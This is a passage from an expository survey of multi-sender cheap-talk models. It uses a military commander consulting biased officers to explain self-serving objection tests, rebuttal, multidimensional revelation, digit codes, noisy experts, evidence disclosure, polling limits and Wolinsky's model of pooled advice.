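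The commander can do far better if she uses officer 2 to check exact numbers. Officer 1 names the state, and officer 2 either agrees or recommends a higher action. An objection is *self-serving* if officer 2 would gain from it when officer 1 has told the truth. If officer 1 truthfully says m₁, officer 2 wants m₁ + b₂, so he prefers any action between m₁ and m₁ + 2b₂ to m₁. The commander ignores objections in that range. If officer 2 recommends m₁ + 2b₂ or more, the objection is not self-serving, and she does what he recommends.

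Suppose the state is 0.5. With b₂ = 1/12, officer 2 wants 0.583.

- If officer 1 says 0.5, officer 2 needs to recommend at least 0.667 to have any effect. That is as far above his favourite action as 0.5 is below it, so he gains nothing by objecting.
- If officer 1 says 0.45, an objection of 0.617 is enough. Officer 2 much prefers this to 0.45, so he objects. Officer 1 wanted 0.417 and ends up 0.2 away from it, when honesty would have left him only 0.083 away.
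- If officer 1 says 0.499, an objection of 0.666 is enough. Officer 2 only just prefers it to 0.499, but he still objects, so even a tiny understatement backfires.

Officer 1 has no wish to overstate the enemy's strength, so he tells the truth.

The commander's response to an objection is easier to justify than the harsh punishments she needs when opposed officers report at the same time. Officer 2 gains nothing by contradicting an honest colleague, so if he objects, she has good reason to think that officer 1 lied. She then takes officer 2's number as the true state, which is less convincing, because in the second case he recommends 0.617 when the state is 0.5. She can believe his number only because he never objects in equilibrium.

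The test stops working near the top of the range because officer 2's objection must lead to an action of m₁ + 2b₂, and the commander will not choose an action above 1. She therefore learns the exact state only when it is below 1 − 2b₂, which is 5/6 here. In higher states, officer 1 tells her only that the state is above 5/6, and she chooses the midpoint, 11/12. Her expected payoff is −(1/6)³/12, or about −0.0004.

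Officer 1's bias does not appear in these calculations. He can want far fewer soldiers and still be useful, as long as officer 2's bias is below 1/2. The officers also don't have to be informative individually. With biases of −0.3 and 0.3, neither would tell the commander anything if she consulted only him, but together they reveal every state below 0.4, which raises her payoff from −0.0833 to −0.018.

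If the state had no upper limit, an objection could always go high enough. Miura (2014), in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages*, confirms that without an upper limit the self-serving test reveals everything when the state is a single number. The test generally fails when the state consists of two numbers. For that case, Miura constructs an extended version of the test and shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the experts' biases are opposed.

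### Extremists and the order of speaking

In Krishna and Morgan's terms, an expert who wants more is an *extremist* if he prefers the highest possible action to the right one in every state. In the uniform-quadratic model, this means a bias of at least 1/2. An expert who wants less is an extremist if he always prefers the lowest possible action to the right one. If both officers are extremists, no monotonic equilibrium conveys any information, even though their biases are opposed.

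To see why, suppose that the commander did learn every state in some part of the range. Officer 2, an extremist who wants more soldiers, would raise the action after an honest report if he could, so he must have no effective objection to it. But then officer 1 can report a slightly lower state, and officer 2 has no effective objection to that either. Dividing the states into intervals fails too. At each break, one officer would have to be indifferent between the neighbouring actions. With a bias of 1/2, this requires two intervals whose lengths differ by 2, which is impossible because the whole range has length 1. Krishna and Morgan call this result the crossfire effect, after *Crossfire*, an American television show that set a right-winger against a left-winger.

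One extremist does no harm if he speaks first. Suppose officer 1 has a bias of −1/2 and officer 2 a bias of 1/3. The self-serving test reveals every state below 1/3, and the commander's payoff is −0.0247, compared with −0.0833 from either officer alone. If they speak in the opposite order, the only monotonic equilibrium is babbling. The second speaker must object to false reports and accept true ones, but an extremist would object to both.

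The same problem is weaker with moderate officers. Under the self-serving test, the hidden part of the range has length 2|b₂|, where b₂ is the last speaker's bias, so the commander should let the less biased officer speak last. With biases of 0.1 and −0.15, this reduces her loss from 0.0023 to 0.0007. The hidden states lie at the top of the range if the last speaker wants more soldiers and at the bottom if he wants fewer.

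### A round of rebuttal

When one of two opposed experts cannot help reveal the state, the other often can. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan add rebuttal to the debate and find that opposed experts can then reveal everything.

One way to arrange this with biases of −1/12 and 1/12 is to let officer 1 speak again after officer 2. If the state is at most 5/6, officer 1 names it and the commander applies the self-serving test to officer 2's objection, as before. If the state is higher, officer 1 says only that it is above 5/6, officer 2 names the exact state, and officer 1 may object. The commander then applies the test in the opposite direction, ignoring an objection unless it lowers the action by at least 2|b₁|, or 1/6.

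Suppose the state is 0.9. Officer 2 wants 0.983 and might say 0.95. Officer 1 can then object and lower the action to 0.783. He does so because 0.783 is only 0.033 from the 0.817 he wants, while 0.95 is 0.133 away. Officer 2 ends up 0.2 from his favourite action, instead of the 0.083 he would have got by being honest. Officer 1 can't gain by naming a low number at the start, because officer 2 would object and push the action above 0.9.

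This arrangement requires that there is no state in which both officers are extreme. Officer 2 is extreme when he prefers the maximum action to the right one, which happens in states above 1 − 2b₂. Officer 1 is extreme when he prefers the minimum action to the right one, which happens in states below 2|b₁|. With biases of −1/12 and 1/12, these are the states above 5/6 and below 1/6, so at least one officer can check the other in every state. With biases of −0.3 and 0.3, both officers are extreme between 0.4 and 0.6, and neither can check the other there. The two regions don't overlap exactly when |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1/2. Two opposed officers who report at the same time can reveal everything under the same condition.

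Rebuttal does not help when both officers want a higher action, because the last word is useful only to someone who wants to undo what the previous speaker did. If the state is 0.5 and officer 2 reports 0.51, officer 1 likes the result and has no reason to correct it. He could threaten to push the action far too high, but if he were willing to do that when the state is 0.5, he would be even more willing when the state is 0.51 and the report is true.

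### Private and public advice

Keeping the officers apart helps the commander most when they are biased in the same direction. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, private reports can give her a payoff of zero, while hearing the officers in turn gives her at most −0.0083 in any monotonic equilibrium. With biases of −1/12 and 1/12, hearing them in the same room lowers her payoff by at most 0.0004, and allowing a rebuttal can eliminate that loss.

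The decision maker does not have to collect private reports at the same time. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts with identical preferences who first choose what to investigate and then advise her. In one version, she consults the first expert and may then tell the second something about what she heard. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, because in that equilibrium her message to the second expert carries no information. So a commander can interview two officers days apart, as long as the second learns nothing about what the first said.

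Privacy also helps in some settings where the decision maker is unsure what the experts want. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li analyses an example in which each of two perfectly informed experts knows his own bias but the decision maker does not. Simultaneous advice is the most efficient, followed by advice in turn. A hierarchy, in which the second expert can only block the first one's message or let it through, is the least efficient, though it still does moderately well.

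In other settings, the experts want to look competent rather than to influence the action. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) considers a judge who must choose between an expert and an uninformed quack, each of whom wants to be chosen. The main application is a human evaluator who compares two chatbots' answers when only one chatbot has access to the relevant information. The judge has a rough idea of the truth, so she can reject some answers as impossible. If both answers are possible, she favours the more extreme one, so the quack gains nothing by giving safe, moderate answers. When the two report simultaneously, the expert tells the truth, and no more elaborate debate would help the judge choose correctly more often. If the quack heard the expert first, he could repeat the expert's answer.

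Privacy can also mean limiting what outsiders learn. Bag and Sharma (2019), in *Sequential Expert Advice*, study two experts who advise in turn and care about their careers. They find that secrecy leads to better decisions than transparency because the second expert changes the outcome more often. If both experts tend to be well informed, the second changes the outcome only under secrecy.

These comparisons usually assume that the experts play the equilibrium that suits the decision maker. Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, question this assumption in a game without hidden information, where a manager needs at least one expert to support a project. In one of their examples, a teenager needs permission from either parent. If the parents answer simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which both allow everything, because each expects the other to say yes and sees no point in refusing.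 Hu and Sobel find this equilibrium implausible. When they repeatedly eliminate strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, only the outcome that the parents like best survives.

The same objection applies to the lower-report rule. In Hu and Sobel's game, asking in turn can match but never beat the plausible outcome of asking simultaneously. The teenager first asks each parent for the thing he wants most. If both refuse, he asks them again, this time accepting either of his two favourites, and he keeps adding options until one parent agrees.

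## How much must the experts' information overlap?

The checks described so far work because both officers know θ exactly, so a contradiction proves that one of them lied. Officers who make mistakes can contradict each other even when both are honest. In an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth, the commander expects no lies, so she attributes every contradiction to a mistake, and a liar can pass for an honest officer who made one.

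Battaglini's test of equilibria, which the lower-report rule failed, uses what theorists call *replacement noise*: with a small probability ε, an officer unknowingly sees a random number instead of the true state. Suppose the random number, like the state, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the officers report different numbers r₁ and r₂, there are three possibilities. Officer 2 was mistaken and the state is r₁, or officer 1 was mistaken and the state is r₂, or both were mistaken and the state could be anything. The commander's best action is

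y = [(1 − ε)(r₁ + r₂) + ε/2] / (2 − ε),

which is almost exactly halfway between the reports when ε is small. Rarer mistakes do not help her. They make contradictions less common, but when one occurs, each officer is still as likely as the other to be the one who erred. An officer with a bias of 1/40 who sees 0.5 can therefore report 0.55 and get an action of about 0.525, which is his favourite.

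Battaglini concludes that full revelation about a single number fails this test. His conclusion holds for all biases only if both officers report exactly what they saw. For equilibria in which they report something else, his proof requires both biases to be large. He points out that this leaves a gap. Each officer might report only part of what he knows, so that neither report identifies the state but the two together do. Such reports need never contradict each other.

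### Dividing a question that has two parts

Suppose the commander must decide how many infantry companies and artillery batteries to send. An infantry officer and a gunner both know the right numbers, and both want more of each than she does. The infantry officer's favourite decision is 2 companies and 1 battery above the right numbers, and the gunner's is 1 company and 2 batteries above them. Each wants the decision to be as close as possible to his favourite, measured in a straight line on a graph with companies on one axis and batteries on the other.

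Each analyst in the budget example was biased about only one item, whereas both officers here are biased about both numbers. Battaglini's construction still works because each officer agrees with the commander about some exchange of companies for batteries. If x is the number of companies and y is the number of batteries, the commander asks the gunner for 2x + y and the infantry officer for x + 2y, then solves the two equations. If the right numbers are 10 companies and 4 batteries, the honest answers are 24 and 18, from which she recovers 10 and 4.

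Once the gunner has answered 24, the infantry officer can only choose among decisions for which 2x + y = 24. If he says 21 instead of 18, the commander sends 9 companies and 6 batteries. If he says 15, she sends 11 companies and 2 batteries. Both decisions are 3.2 away from his favourite of 12 and 5, while the right decision is 2.2 away. He can't do better than telling the truth, because the line of decisions open to him runs at right angles to his bias, so the right decision is the point on it closest to his favourite. The same is true of the gunner.

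The officers cannot easily collude either. Both would prefer 11 companies and 5 batteries to the right decision, so they might agree beforehand to answer 27 and 21, which would produce it. But if the gunner says 27, the infantry officer does best to say 20.4, and the gunner then does best to say 25.9. Each officer's best response to the other's exaggeration is an exaggeration four fifths as large, so only the truth is stable. Battaglini proves that with squared losses, and given how the decision maker combines the answers, truthful answers are always the experts' only equilibrium. Under the lower-report rule, by contrast, inflated reports sustain each other.

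The result holds for biases of any size, so it bears on the dispute about committees. A legislature could learn everything from extreme committee members if it chose their jurisdictions well. It might then accept every proposal a committee made. An observer might mistake this for weakness, although the legislature had picked the one question on which the committee would propose what the legislature wanted.

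In theory, the construction works if the two biases differ even slightly in direction, but in practice, nearly parallel biases would make the decision very sensitive to error. If the gunner's bias were 2 companies and 1.1 batteries, the commander would have to ask the infantry officer for 2x + 1.1y. If he then overestimated the batteries needed by 0.1, she would send 1.1 batteries too many. With the original biases, the same mistake would add only 0.13.

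As in the budget example, the two answers can also describe an impossible state, such as a negative number of companies. Ambrus and Takahashi worked out how much bias is compatible with full revelation when the set of possible states is bounded. If the states form a disc of radius 1, full revelation is possible exactly when the biases point in the same direction or neither is longer than 1. If they form a line segment of length 2, the same width as the disc, full revelation is possible with opposed biases only if the lengths of the biases add up to at most 1.

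The disc allows more because the commander can choose a punishment to the side of an officer's favourite. After conflicting reports, she works out what the infantry officer's favourite would be if he were the liar. She then draws a line through the centre of the disc, at right angles to the direction of that favourite. The line meets the edge at two points, both at least 1 away from his favourite, so either would deter him. The two points are 2 apart, so at least one of them is also at least 1 away from the gunner's favourite and would deter the gunner too.

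In a square with sides of length 1, two officers who both want more companies and more batteries can reveal everything, however biased they are, because the commander can punish either of them by sending the minimum of both. But full revelation is impossible if one officer's bias exceeds 1/2 on both numbers and the other wants even slightly less of one of them. When the right decision is the minimum of both, only sending that minimum deters the first officer from exaggerating. However, the second officer would want to provoke that response when the right numbers are a little higher. Ambrus and Takahashi also show that for very large biases, extra rounds of talk do not change whether full revelation is possible. Under mild conditions on the probabilities of the states, the commander can still learn something about a question with several parts from two officers with biases of any size, unless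 the biases point in exactly opposite directions.

### Dividing a single number

The commander can divide a single number into parts, even though it has no natural ones. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013), each expert in effect reports one digit of a two-digit code for the state. A version with ordinary decimal digits shows how this works.

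The first two decimals of θ divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 cells. Officer 1 reports the second decimal. Officer 2 adds the two decimals together and reports the last digit of the sum. In state 0.237, officer 1 says 3 and officer 2 says 5. The commander subtracts 3 from 5 to find that the first decimal is 2, and she chooses 0.235, the middle of the cell from 0.23 to 0.24. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, she adds 10.)

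With a bias of 1/40, officer 1 would like an action of 0.262. If he says 2 instead of 3, the commander works out that the first decimal is 3 and chooses 0.325. If he says 4, she chooses 0.145. He wants to move the action only slightly, but any lie he tells moves it by at least 0.09, and any lie officer 2 tells moves it by at least 0.1. If the commander instead asked officer 2 for the first decimal and officer 1 for the second, officer 1 could say 6 instead of 3 and get 0.265, which is almost exactly what he wants.

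If the officers never make mistakes, the commander's expected loss under this code is a thousandth of what it would be if she talked to one of them alone.

The code needs a range of states that is wide compared with the biases. Suppose it uses n different digits instead of ten. There are then n² cells, and the smallest jump that a lie can cause is n − 1 cells. To deter lying in every state, the jump must be at least twice the bias plus the width of one cell. In a range of length 1, this means that

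(n − 2)/n² ≥ 2b.

A bias of 1/40 allows up to 17 digits, and so 289 cells. If the bias is above 1/16, no number of digits works. More digits make the cells narrower, which the commander wants, but they also shorten the jumps that keep the officers honest. A wider range eases this conflict. If the range has a large length W, the cells can be as narrow as about 4b²/W, where b is the bias, so widening the range makes the commander's decision more accurate even in absolute terms.

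The equilibrium survives replacement noise because every pair of digits corresponds to some cell, so the commander never hears a contradiction. If each officer has a 1 percent chance of seeing a random number, the commander is about 98 percent sure that the digits 3 and 5 point to the right cell. She allows for mistakes by raising her action from 0.235 to 0.240, and such small shifts do not make lying worthwhile. Ambrus and Lu prove that she can get as close to the state as she likes, with a probability as near to 1 as she likes, if the range is wide enough and mistakes are rare enough. Their result holds even if the biases vary with the state and change direction. It is compatible with Battaglini's impossibility proof for large biases because the codes approach full revelation without reaching it.

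But the code has no redundancy, so a mistake by either officer usually sends the action to a cell far from the right one. With biases of 1/40 and a 1 percent chance of a mistake, the commander's payoff is about −0.0033, which is worse than the −0.0023 or so she would get by letting one officer decide. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1 percent, the code is better, with a payoff of −0.0003 compared with −0.0008 for letting one officer decide. Ambrus and Lu conclude that a decision maker with a large state space can do better by consulting several experts than by handing the decision to one of them, but this depends on how rare mistakes are.

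Small measurement errors are harder to deal with than rare large ones. Suppose the state is 0.24, officer 1 sees 0.2399 and officer 2 sees 0.2401. They honestly say 3 and 6, and the commander chooses 0.335. An officer who sees a number near the border of a cell therefore has reason to misreport it, which gives his colleague reason to misreport too, and these adjustments can spread until the code no longer works. Ambrus and Lu leave open how much experts can reveal in a single round with this kind of noise.

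They offer two remedies. The first works only for some kinds of error. Officer 1 begins by announcing the borders of the cells, which he chooses so that his colleague's observation is certain to fall in the same cell as his own. Both officers then use the code. The second remedy is an impartial mediator who collects the reports privately. If two honest officers could have made them, he passes them on. If not, he replaces them with an invented pair centred on a random number, which may be enormously far from the truth. This makes honesty an equilibrium even when the errors are large, as long as their size has a limit. However, it relies on an infinite range of states, which lets the mediator threaten an infinite expected loss.

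More experts can make up for a narrow range. *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders* (Rubanov, 2025) constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of experts grows. The equilibrium allows biases comparable in size to the whole range, needs only two messages per expert, and holds under replacement noise.

### Experts who have only a rough idea

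Under replacement noise, an expert can be almost sure of the state, unlike the two officers in the fog, who are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. In their case, the state is 0 if the enemy is weak and 1 if it is strong, with equal probability. Losses are still squared, so the commander's best action is the probability that the enemy is strong.

If she asks one officer and he is honest, she chooses 0.2 or 0.8. A lie moves the action by 0.6 and benefits him only if his bias is more than half of that, so he is honest if his bias is at most 0.3. If she asks two honest officers, she chooses 0.06 when both say "weak", 0.5 when they disagree and 0.94 when both say "strong". Each report now moves the action by only 0.44, so honesty requires a bias of at most 0.22. An officer with a bias of 0.25 would tell the truth if she asked only him, but two such officers cannot both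 be honest if she intends to combine their reports.

Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, describes a trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' signals the decision maker can combine. This makes full revelation impossible in his model, but the outcome approaches full efficiency either as the experts' signals become more precise or as the number of experts grows. In the fog example, by contrast, officers with small biases can reveal everything, because each has only two possible observations and cannot exaggerate slightly.

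If both officers only estimate the right numbers of companies and batteries, the commander would like each of them to report both estimates so that she could average them. But she can trust each officer only on the one combination she asks him about, so she loses the rest of his information. Valsecchi similarly describes Battaglini's result as a conflict between aggregating information and extracting it. Suppose each estimate has an independent error with a variance of 1, and the commander has no prior information about the right numbers. Averaging would leave an error variance of 0.5 for each number, but solving the two equations leaves a variance of about 2.8.

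Austen-Smith's 1993 model is closer to the fog example. It has two possible states and two biased experts, who each receive one of two conditionally independent signals. Valsecchi reports that these experts disclose more when they speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously, and that whether their biases are alike or opposed matters little. When experts know the state exactly, private reports work better and the direction of the biases matters much more. Results about perfectly informed experts are therefore a poor guide to experts whose errors are unrelated.

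### Experts who choose what to learn

Atakan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which two biased experts with identical preferences choose to carry out the same investigation, even though nobody could check them if they learned unrelated pieces of information, as in Wolinsky's model. They get the same finding and report it honestly. The decision maker sees what each expert has chosen to investigate but not what he finds. The overlap makes the experts believable, and they want her to believe them.

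In the main example, the probability that the state is the second of two possible ones, say that the enemy is strong, is 0.45 before anyone investigates. The investigation that suits the officers best has two equally likely findings, one of which lowers the probability to 0.3 while the other raises it to 0.6. The commander has four plans. She chooses plan A when the probability is 0.3 and plan D when it is 0.6. At 0.4, plans B and C are equally good for her and better than the other two. The officers' payoffs might look like this:

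| Commander's response | Officers' payoff if the finding is 0.3 | Officers' payoff if the finding is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 4 |
| Plan D | 4 | 2 |
| Plan B | −1 | 3 |
| Plan C | 3 | −1 |
| Plan B or C with equal chances | 1 | 1 |

A single officer would lie about either finding, because the lie would bring him 4 instead of 2. With two officers, a lie by one contradicts the other's report. The commander then takes the probability to be 0.4 and picks plan B or plan C at random. The liar gets 1 whichever finding he lied about, so the commander does not need to know who lied or what the officers found. She does need to randomize, because always picking plan C would reward a lie about the lower finding, and always picking plan B would reward a lie about the higher one.

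Atakan and colleagues prove that a response of this kind always exists for the investigation the experts like best. If every response she could justify rewarded a lie about some finding, the experts could have done better with a vaguer investigation that led her to one of those responses, so the original would not have been their favourite. The proof does not cover other investigations. If the officers in the example learned for certain whether the enemy was strong, they would not report it honestly, because the plans that are best for the commander when she is certain are the worst for them.

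The investigation in the example is not very accurate. It gives the lower finding 64 percent of the time when the enemy is weak and the higher finding 67 percent of the time when the enemy is strong. These errors do not weaken the check, because both officers see the same finding, so if their reports contradict each other, one of them has lied. But the second officer adds no information of his own, so the commander learns only what one officer could have told her if she could trust him.

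The decision maker may not benefit even from hearing the truth. The equilibrium gives each expert the payoff he would get if he could commit to reporting honestly, but it doesn't guarantee her any gain. In another of Atakan and colleagues' examples, with the same prior (0.45) and the same two findings (0.3 and 0.6), one plan is at least as good for her as any other at all three probabilities. She can follow that plan whatever the experts find, so their reports don't help her. The same game has another equilibrium in which the experts choose a more revealing investigation, which leads to a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and she gains from it. Atakan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium that helps the decision maker exists at almost every prior where the experts can gain from persuading her. But the experts decide what to investigate, and they may prefer the first equilibrium.

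Full revelation follows only when the experts want the decision maker to know everything. They do in the uniform-quadratic model, where vagueness hurts them as much as it hurts her. In that model, two experts biased in the same direction would both choose to learn the exact state and report it honestly.

### Evidence that experts can hide

Overlap works differently when experts have evidence that they can hide but not fake. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, each sender may or may not have evidence, and wants the decision maker's estimate to be either as high or as low as possible, whatever the truth. If the commander knew that an officer had a photograph of the enemy's camp, she would assume the worst when he kept it back, which would push him to show it. But because he may not have one, she can't tell whether he is hiding anything, and he can sometimes benefit from withholding it.

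Suppose the commander would put the probability that the enemy is strong at s if she saw the photograph, and s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Officer 1 wants her estimate to be high, and he has a copy of the photograph half the time. He shows it if s is higher than the estimate she would make if he showed nothing. That estimate is 0.41, which is below 0.5 because he may be hiding a photograph with a low s.

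A second officer, officer 2, wants the estimate to be low and independently has a copy of the same photograph half the time. Alone, he would show it whenever s was below 0.59. When the commander consults both officers, officer 1 shows only numbers above 0.5 and officer 2 shows only numbers below 0.5, so each discloses less than he would alone. If neither shows anything, officer 1 may be hiding a low number, but officer 2 may equally be hiding a high one. Her estimate after silence therefore rises from 0.41 to 0.5, so officer 1 now hides numbers between the two. The same reasoning applies to officer 2 in reverse. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves that both senders disclose less than they would alone whenever they have opposing biases, may hold the same evidence and can show it for free.

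An ally has the opposite effect. If officer 2 also wanted a high estimate, silence from both would look worse than silence from one, because either of them could have shown good news. Both would then show every number above 0.33.

The commander in this example would do no better with officer 1 alone than with both officers, although the paper concludes that some decision makers would do better with either of two opposed senders alone than with both. With both officers, she sees any given number half the time, because she sees it whenever the officer who likes it has a copy. With officer 1 alone, she would see numbers above 0.41 half the time and never see lower ones. When both report, officer 2 shows her the numbers that officer 1 has started to hide.

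If the senders' evidence is conditionally independent and free to show, each discloses exactly what he would disclose alone. But if showing evidence is costly, a second sender can harm the decision maker even when the evidence is conditionally independent. A sender who stays silent to avoid the cost makes a bad impression, but he expects the other sender's evidence to correct part of it, so he has less reason to disclose. In one of the paper's examples, a single sender shows both kinds of evidence that favour him. When the decision maker also consults an opponent, each sender shows only the strongest kind, and her expected payoff falls from −0.186 to −0.190.

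## Why does honesty fail when many people are asked and nothing binds the listener?

The checks so far use two or three well-informed officers, but a commander may have to rely on many people who each know very little. Suppose she sends n patrols to random places along the front. Each patrol meets enemy troops with probability θ, which measures the enemy's strength, and otherwise sees nothing. Given θ, the patrols' findings are independent. Each patrol leader privately reports "yes" or "no", and the commander acts on her best estimate of θ. She cannot commit in advance to how she will use the reports. As before, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and losses are quadratic.

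If all the leaders were honest, she could learn the enemy's strength almost exactly by sending enough patrols. This is called *information aggregation*, which means that as the group grows, its decision approaches the one its pooled information would support. It doesn't require everyone to be honest, and some of the groups below reach the right decision even though most members ignore what they know.

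### The limit on honest respondents

If all n leaders are honest and k of them say "yes", the commander's best estimate of θ is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

With no patrols the estimate is 1/2, and one patrol reporting "yes" raises it to 2/3. With n patrols, changing one report from "no" to "yes" raises the estimate by 1/(n + 2), whatever the others report.

Consider a leader with a bias of b who met nobody, and imagine for a moment that he knows the other reports. If he is honest, the commander's estimate m is also his own best estimate, because they then have the same information. His favourite action is m + b, so honesty leaves the action b too low for him. A false "yes" would raise it to m + 1/(n + 2). He stays honest only if the lie overshoots his favourite by at least as much as honesty falls short of it:

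1/(n + 2) − b ≥ b, or b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

This condition doesn't involve the other reports, so it makes no difference that he can't see them. A leader who did meet the enemy has no reason to deny it, since he wants a higher action.

A bias of 1/20 allows at most eight honest respondents. With eight patrols, a leader's lie moves the action by 0.1, from 0.05 below his favourite to 0.05 above it. Both are equally far from his favourite, so he is just willing to tell the truth. With 98 patrols, a lie moves the action by only 0.01, so every leader who met nobody would rather say "yes". A bias of 1/1000 raises the limit to 498 respondents.

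The commander can still ask 98 leaders, listen to eight and ignore the other 90, who then have no reason to care how they answer. With n honest respondents, her expected payoff is −1/(6(n + 2)). With eight, that is −0.0167, or a typical error of about 0.13. If 998 leaders were honest, the typical error would be a tenth of that.

Comparing the reports does not help the listener, because two honest leaders contradict each other half the time when θ is 1/2. She also cannot punish contradictions as she could with two officers who both know θ. If everyone is honest, every number of "yes" reports from 0 to n is equally likely. Because honest leaders could produce any set of reports, the rules of probability fix her belief after each one, and she cannot choose an action to punish them.

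### Polls of people with different biases

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) studies a policymaker who polls constituents before choosing a policy. The constituents have noisy yes-or-no signals and differing biases. Full revelation is an equilibrium in small samples but not in large ones. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) gives the same explanation as above, that a false answer can push the policy past the respondent's favourite only if each answer carries enough weight.

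Morgan and Stocken find equilibria in large polls where centrists, whose biases are close to zero, answer truthfully, while extremists give the answer that suits their bias, whatever their signal. As the poll grows, the range of biases that counts as centrist shrinks towards zero, and so does the centrists' share of the sample. But the number of centrists keeps growing, and the policymaker's decision approaches the right one.

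The limit derived above shows how this can happen. Suppose the respondents' biases are spread evenly from −1/2 to 1/2, and the policymaker knows each respondent's bias. For m of them to be honest, each of those m must have a bias no larger than 1/(2(m + 2)) in either direction. In a sample of 99, nine people meet this limit. In a sample of 9,999, only 99 do. The honest share falls from 9 percent to 1 percent, yet the policymaker learns much more. Her expected payoffs from both samples are below, alongside those from two other groups, one in which everyone is honest and one in which everyone has a bias of 1/20 and she listens to eight people.

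| People polled | Everyone honest | Biases spread evenly | Everyone biased by 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.0167 | −0.0417 | −0.0167 |
| 99 | −0.0017 | −0.0152 | −0.0167 |
| 9,999 | −0.00002 | −0.0017 | −0.0167 |

Strategic answers make polling inefficient, since 9,999 people with varied biases give the policymaker only as much information as 99 honest ones. She can still eventually get the decision right unless too few people want roughly what she wants. Morgan and Stocken find that information aggregates if the policymaker is a moderate, with enough people biased in each direction around her, and that full aggregation is impossible if she is ideologically isolated. In the last column, everyone is on the same side of her, and she learns no more from 9,999 respondents than from eight.

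A policymaker who cannot observe individual biases has to correct for them in the totals. Suppose she polls 1,000 people, of whom 20 percent always say "yes", 20 percent always say "no" and the rest are honest. If θ is 0.7, about 62 percent will say "yes". Without a correction, her estimate is 0.62, with a margin of error of 3 points. Subtracting the 20 percent who always say "yes" and dividing by the honest share gives 0.42/0.6, which is the correct 0.7, but the division also widens the margin of error to 5 points. Morgan and Stocken show that standard polling statistics give the wrong estimate and the wrong margin of error when respondents are strategic, and they construct estimators that allow for it.

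Honesty is also limited in other kinds of poll. In Burke and Taylor (2008), *What's in a poll?*, respondents to a pre-election survey want to influence how other people vote. Truthful reporting of preferences is an equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting costs almost nothing, but not if the electorate is large or voting is costly. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Meirowitz in which two candidates read a poll before choosing their platforms. In that model, truthful answers about exact preferences are almost never an equilibrium. Respondents can convey some information if the poll asks only which party they prefer, though some will name a party they don't intend to vote for.

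Good information does not guarantee good decisions either. In *A model of flops*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2013) study a firm that surveys many consumers, some sincere and some strategic, and designs a product based on the average answer. If the firm and the consumers agree about how many are sincere, the survey loses a great deal of information and many products fail. If they disagree, the survey aggregates the information, but some products still fail.

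### Unrelated pieces of information

A patrol leader can be honest because a lie might push the decision maker's action higher than the leader wants. This reason for honesty disappears when the decision maker has only two options, because a respondent then needs to know only which option he prefers in cases where his report would change the decision.

*Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky 1999, final version 2002) studies experts who hold unrelated pieces of information and share the same preferences, which differ from the decision maker's. Suppose ten officers have each inspected a different one of ten enemy posts. Each post is weak with probability 0.4, independently of the others. If S posts are weak, an attack is worth S − 4.75 to the commander and S − 6.25 to every officer, while staying put is worth zero to all of them. The commander therefore wants to attack if at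 least five posts are weak, while the officers want to attack only if at least seven are. Without advice, the commander expects four weak posts and stays put.

Suppose the commander believes the officers and attacks whenever five or more report a weak post. An officer's report then matters only if exactly four of his colleagues report a weak post. If his own post is weak too, an honest report would bring the total to five and she would attack, but he would rather she didn't. He therefore reports a strong post whatever he saw. Every officer reasons the same way, so the commander learns nothing.

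Wolinsky shows that no other equilibrium does better as long as the decision maker cannot commit herself and the experts cannot talk to each other. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, prove the result for a slightly more general version of the model: in every equilibrium, the decision maker does what she would have done without advice. Here dishonesty does ruin the decision, because the commander never attacks, although enough posts are weak for her to want to in 37 percent of cases. In some of those cases the officers want an attack as well. Even when all ten posts are weak, no officer says so, because he considers only the situation in which his report would tip the decision.

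The commander does better if the officers can confer. If all ten pool their findings and advise her jointly, they recommend an attack when at least seven posts are weak, and she follows the recommendation. They have no reason to mislead her, because their joint report decides the outcome in every case, not just the marginal one.

Wolinsky's more surprising finding is that the commander can learn even more if the officers confer only within certain groups. The ten officers could form two groups of five, with the commander attacking only if both groups recommend it. Each group recommends an attack if at least three of its own posts are weak. A group with exactly three weak posts knows that its recommendation matters only if the other group also recommends an attack. In that case the other group has 3.3 weak posts on average, and the expected total of 6.3 is just enough for the officers to want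 an attack. If only one group recommends an attack, the commander expects 4.7 weak posts, which is just too few for her to want one, so she follows the rule without having to commit to it.

| How the officers report | Commander's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Separately | 0 |
| All ten together | 0.14 |
| In two groups of five | 0.19 |
| Honestly, if they could be made to | 0.33 |

She does better with two groups because neither knows the other's exact count. When each has three weak posts, both recommend an attack, although they wouldn't if they knew the total was only six. The division also has a drawback, since it prevents an attack when one group has five weak posts and the other has two.

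Evidence can restore full honesty if it lets the experts prove the finding that supports what they want. Cabau and Li suppose that the experts can prove only one of the two possible findings. If an officer can prove that a post is weak but not that it is strong, he withholds the proof and the commander still learns nothing. If he can prove that a post is strong, he does so, because he is more reluctant to attack than the commander. An officer who offers no proof must then have found a weak post, so full revelation is an equilibrium. But the experts may prefer other equilibria, in which some of them reveal less and the decision maker more often does what they want.

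### Votes that do not bind

Shareholders often vote on proposals that management may reject even if a majority supports them. *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (Levit and Malenko, 2010) finds that management can't learn what shareholders think from such a vote when the interests of managers and shareholders are far apart, whereas a binding vote always conveys some information.

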